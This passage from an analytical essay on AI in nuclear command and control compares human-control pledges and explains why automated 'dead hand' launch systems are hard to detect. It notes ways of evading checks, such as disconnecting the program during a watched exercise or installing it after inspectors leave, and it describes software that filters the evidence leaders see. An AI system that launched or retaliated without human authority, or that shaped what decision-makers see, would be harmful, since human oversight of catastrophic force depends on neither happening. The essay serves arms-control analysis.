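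The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for autumn 2026, when India made its statement. Progress in other forums has been slow. The review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In November, UN talks on autonomous weapons such as armed drones ended with a pledge to discuss new rules further within two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported regulation and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

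### What "human control" leaves open

A government could keep one of the promises while breaking another. The table shows how their wording would probably apply to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | US pledge, 2022 | US–China statement, 2024 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends a strike and the president confirms it | Allowed if people also handle the warning data | Allowed | Allowed |
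| An officer in a bunker orders a launch after losing contact with the leaders | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| The president approves replies in advance and switches on an automatic mode | Not allowed | Arguable | Not allowed |
| Software retaliates with a cyberattack | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Lowther and McGiffin proposed the automatic mode for the United States. A government could claim that this mode satisfies the US–China statement because the president made the decision when choosing the replies and switching the mode on. It would be harder to claim that it meets the American pledge, since software would detect the attack and send the order without anyone in between.

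It's unclear whether the American pledge covers the bunker, because the pledge concerns decisions "by the President". If nobody can reach the president or a successor, there may be no such decision to inform or execute. The drafters probably didn't mean to leave an exception, since the pledge begins with "in all cases". But they didn't specify what should happen when no president or successor can be reached, which is when automation is most tempting.

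A larger gap is that none of the texts specifies how much time the person who confirms a recommendation must have, or what evidence that person must see. Suppose a president has four minutes, sees one recommended strike on a screen, and relies on warning data that the same software has filtered and an analyst has only glanced at. This arrangement could satisfy every text in the table, though the president would have almost no way to discover a mistake.

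Isabelle Williams raises this problem in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026. She points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, and could shape how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions. If leaders depend on AI's assessments, or have to use it to keep up, it isn't clear what meaningful human control would be.

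AI may also reach nuclear forces through conventional ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the armed services. The strategy relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and it also aims to integrate nuclear command and control. A general could therefore keep full control of the launch order while software selected most of the information he had about the war.

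Governments have deliberately left room for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve warning and detection. A government that wanted those benefits could still accept stricter conditions on the decision to launch. For instance, it could require at least one piece of evidence that had not been processed by AI, and treat a president's silence as a refusal.

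None of these promises covers cyber retaliation. A state could keep them all and still let software attack a rival's power grid, even one that supplies the rival's nuclear command posts.

### Proving that something does not exist

Nuclear arms control has relied on things inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, because the two missiles carried different warheads.

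A missile that needs a president's order to launch looks the same as one that a computer can launch, and no radiation detector would show the difference. Researchers are trying to predict what a neural network will do by studying its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz don't think these methods are mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. Even perfect methods would help only if inspectors were examining the program actually in use.

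It is harder for a state to show that it has no dead hand than to show that it has one, because it would have to open every system to inspection instead of demonstrating a single machine. Suppose a command network had 200 systems, and one contained a hidden program that could order a launch. Inspectors who examined 20 systems at random would have a 10% chance of including that one. If the program needed changes to five systems, they would have about a 41% chance of examining at least one of the five. They would still have to recognise the program or the changes, and engineers could install the program after the inspectors left.

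No nuclear state is likely to allow inspections, because an inspector checking that it could not retaliate by machine would also learn how to stop it retaliating at all. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that compliance with a ban would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to verify.

### What a state could still show

Inspectors could check some physical barriers to automated launch without reading any code. The strongest is storing warheads away from their missiles, because a program cannot launch a warhead that is not on a missile. Inspectors could count the stored warheads with radiation detectors. But a few storage sites are easy targets, so states that fear a surprise attack would be the least willing to do this. It also would not work for submarines on patrol, which have to carry their warheads.

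A state could also let inspectors confirm that two people must turn keys at each launch site. This would rule out missiles that fire on a radio signal alone, as the Soviet ones could. But a computer could still send the launch order, since the crew can't tell whether a valid code came from a president or a program.

Rivals could watch an exercise that simulates the leaders' deaths and sends the sensors signals of nuclear explosions, and see that no launch order follows. But the owner could disconnect the program for the day, so the exercise would be better evidence of good relations than of human control.

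Cryptography offers a modest improvement. A state could publish a hash of its launch software, a short string of characters calculated from the code. The string reveals almost nothing about the code, but changing even one line would produce a different string. After an accident, investigators could check whether the code they received matched the published hash. They would still have to trust that the real system had been running that code.

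The remaining option is declarations, which the UN resolution asks for. A government could publish who may order a launch if the leaders are dead, and what those people must confirm first. Officers and engineers would know if the statement was false, and some of them might reveal it, but a rival could wait a long time for them to do so. Blair learned about Perimeter from such people, but he described it publicly only in 1993, eight years after it entered service.

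### Making automation less attractive

Since nobody can reliably detect an automated system, it makes sense to reduce the reasons for building one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest stronger second-strike forces, because a state that is confident it can retaliate has less need for a dead hand and less reason to give in to another state's. They add that this removes only the defensive motive, so a government that hopes to use automated threats to help it seize territory would still want them.

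The states with the most reason to automate retaliation have the rivals who least want them better armed. The United States, for example, won't help North Korea hide its missiles. It could avoid making North Korean leaders more afraid of a decapitation strike, but since the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, they probably wouldn't believe an American promise to spare them.

Backup communications are easier for a rival to accept. A buried cable or a spare command aircraft helps a state retaliate after losing its capital, but neither can destroy an enemy missile. A nervous enemy may still see such backups as preparation for war, as Soviet reactions to American flying command posts showed, so it would help to build them in peacetime and explain what they are for.

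More time to decide would reduce mistakes whether a person or a machine was in charge. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution calling on states to take weapons off high alert, as News India Times notes. This would give leaders hours rather than minutes, but only if they could rely on their weapons surviving, or their rivals holding back, for that long. Both sides would also have to do it, because a side that kept its missiles ready would gain an advantage in a crisis.

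A crisis hotline lets one leader tell another that a launch was an accident. It helps only if the person who answers can stop the retaliation, so it can't help when an automated system has no off switch. The message also has to reach the crews monitoring the radar. In 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews, and the launch set off an alarm. A direct link between warning centres might have been more likely to prevent that alarm than a hotline between leaders.

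Williams wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks of nuclear weapons and the systems around them for ways an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. A state can do this alone, without showing its rivals anything, so it is one of the few measures that don't depend on trust.

AI makes such reviews harder. Williams writes that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, assumptions that may not hold for AI. A review team would need both people who build advanced models, who generally don't understand nuclear operations, and nuclear specialists, many of whom don't understand the models. The team would also need to return often. If a supplier updated its software every month and the reviewers returned every five years, 60 versions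 would go into use between visits.

Schwartz and Horowitz also propose that states threaten economic sanctions against any country they discover building an automated launch system. Suppose a government values the system at 10 and would lose 30 through sanctions. The threat deters it only if it expects more than a one in three chance of discovery. Sanctions could therefore encourage secrecy, because a government that announces its system is certain to be punished and one that hides it will probably escape. Secrecy would remove the system's value as a deterrent but leave the risk of an accident. Sanctions would usefully discourage governments from bluffing about automation, but they would have little force against Russia or North Korea, which are already under heavy sanctions.

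Their more ambitious proposal is a legally binding ban among several nuclear powers, each of which would also write it into domestic law. They accept that nobody could check compliance properly, but think a formal promise would give countries more to lose by cheating. A domestic law could also give an engineer or officer grounds to refuse an order to build the system, though mainly in countries where courts and legislatures can restrain the government.

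An unverified ban can work if each state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. In this situation, called a stag hunt, a state holds back if it thinks its rival probably will, so a treaty that raised its estimate of that chance from 40% to 60% would change its decision even without inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would sign the treaty and cheat, because it does better by cheating whatever its rival does.

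The United States and China both have missile submarines and have made the same promise, so a treaty between them could plausibly work like the stag hunt. North Korea has more to gain from automation, and before joining such a treaty it would have to repeal or clarify a law that calls for an automatic strike.
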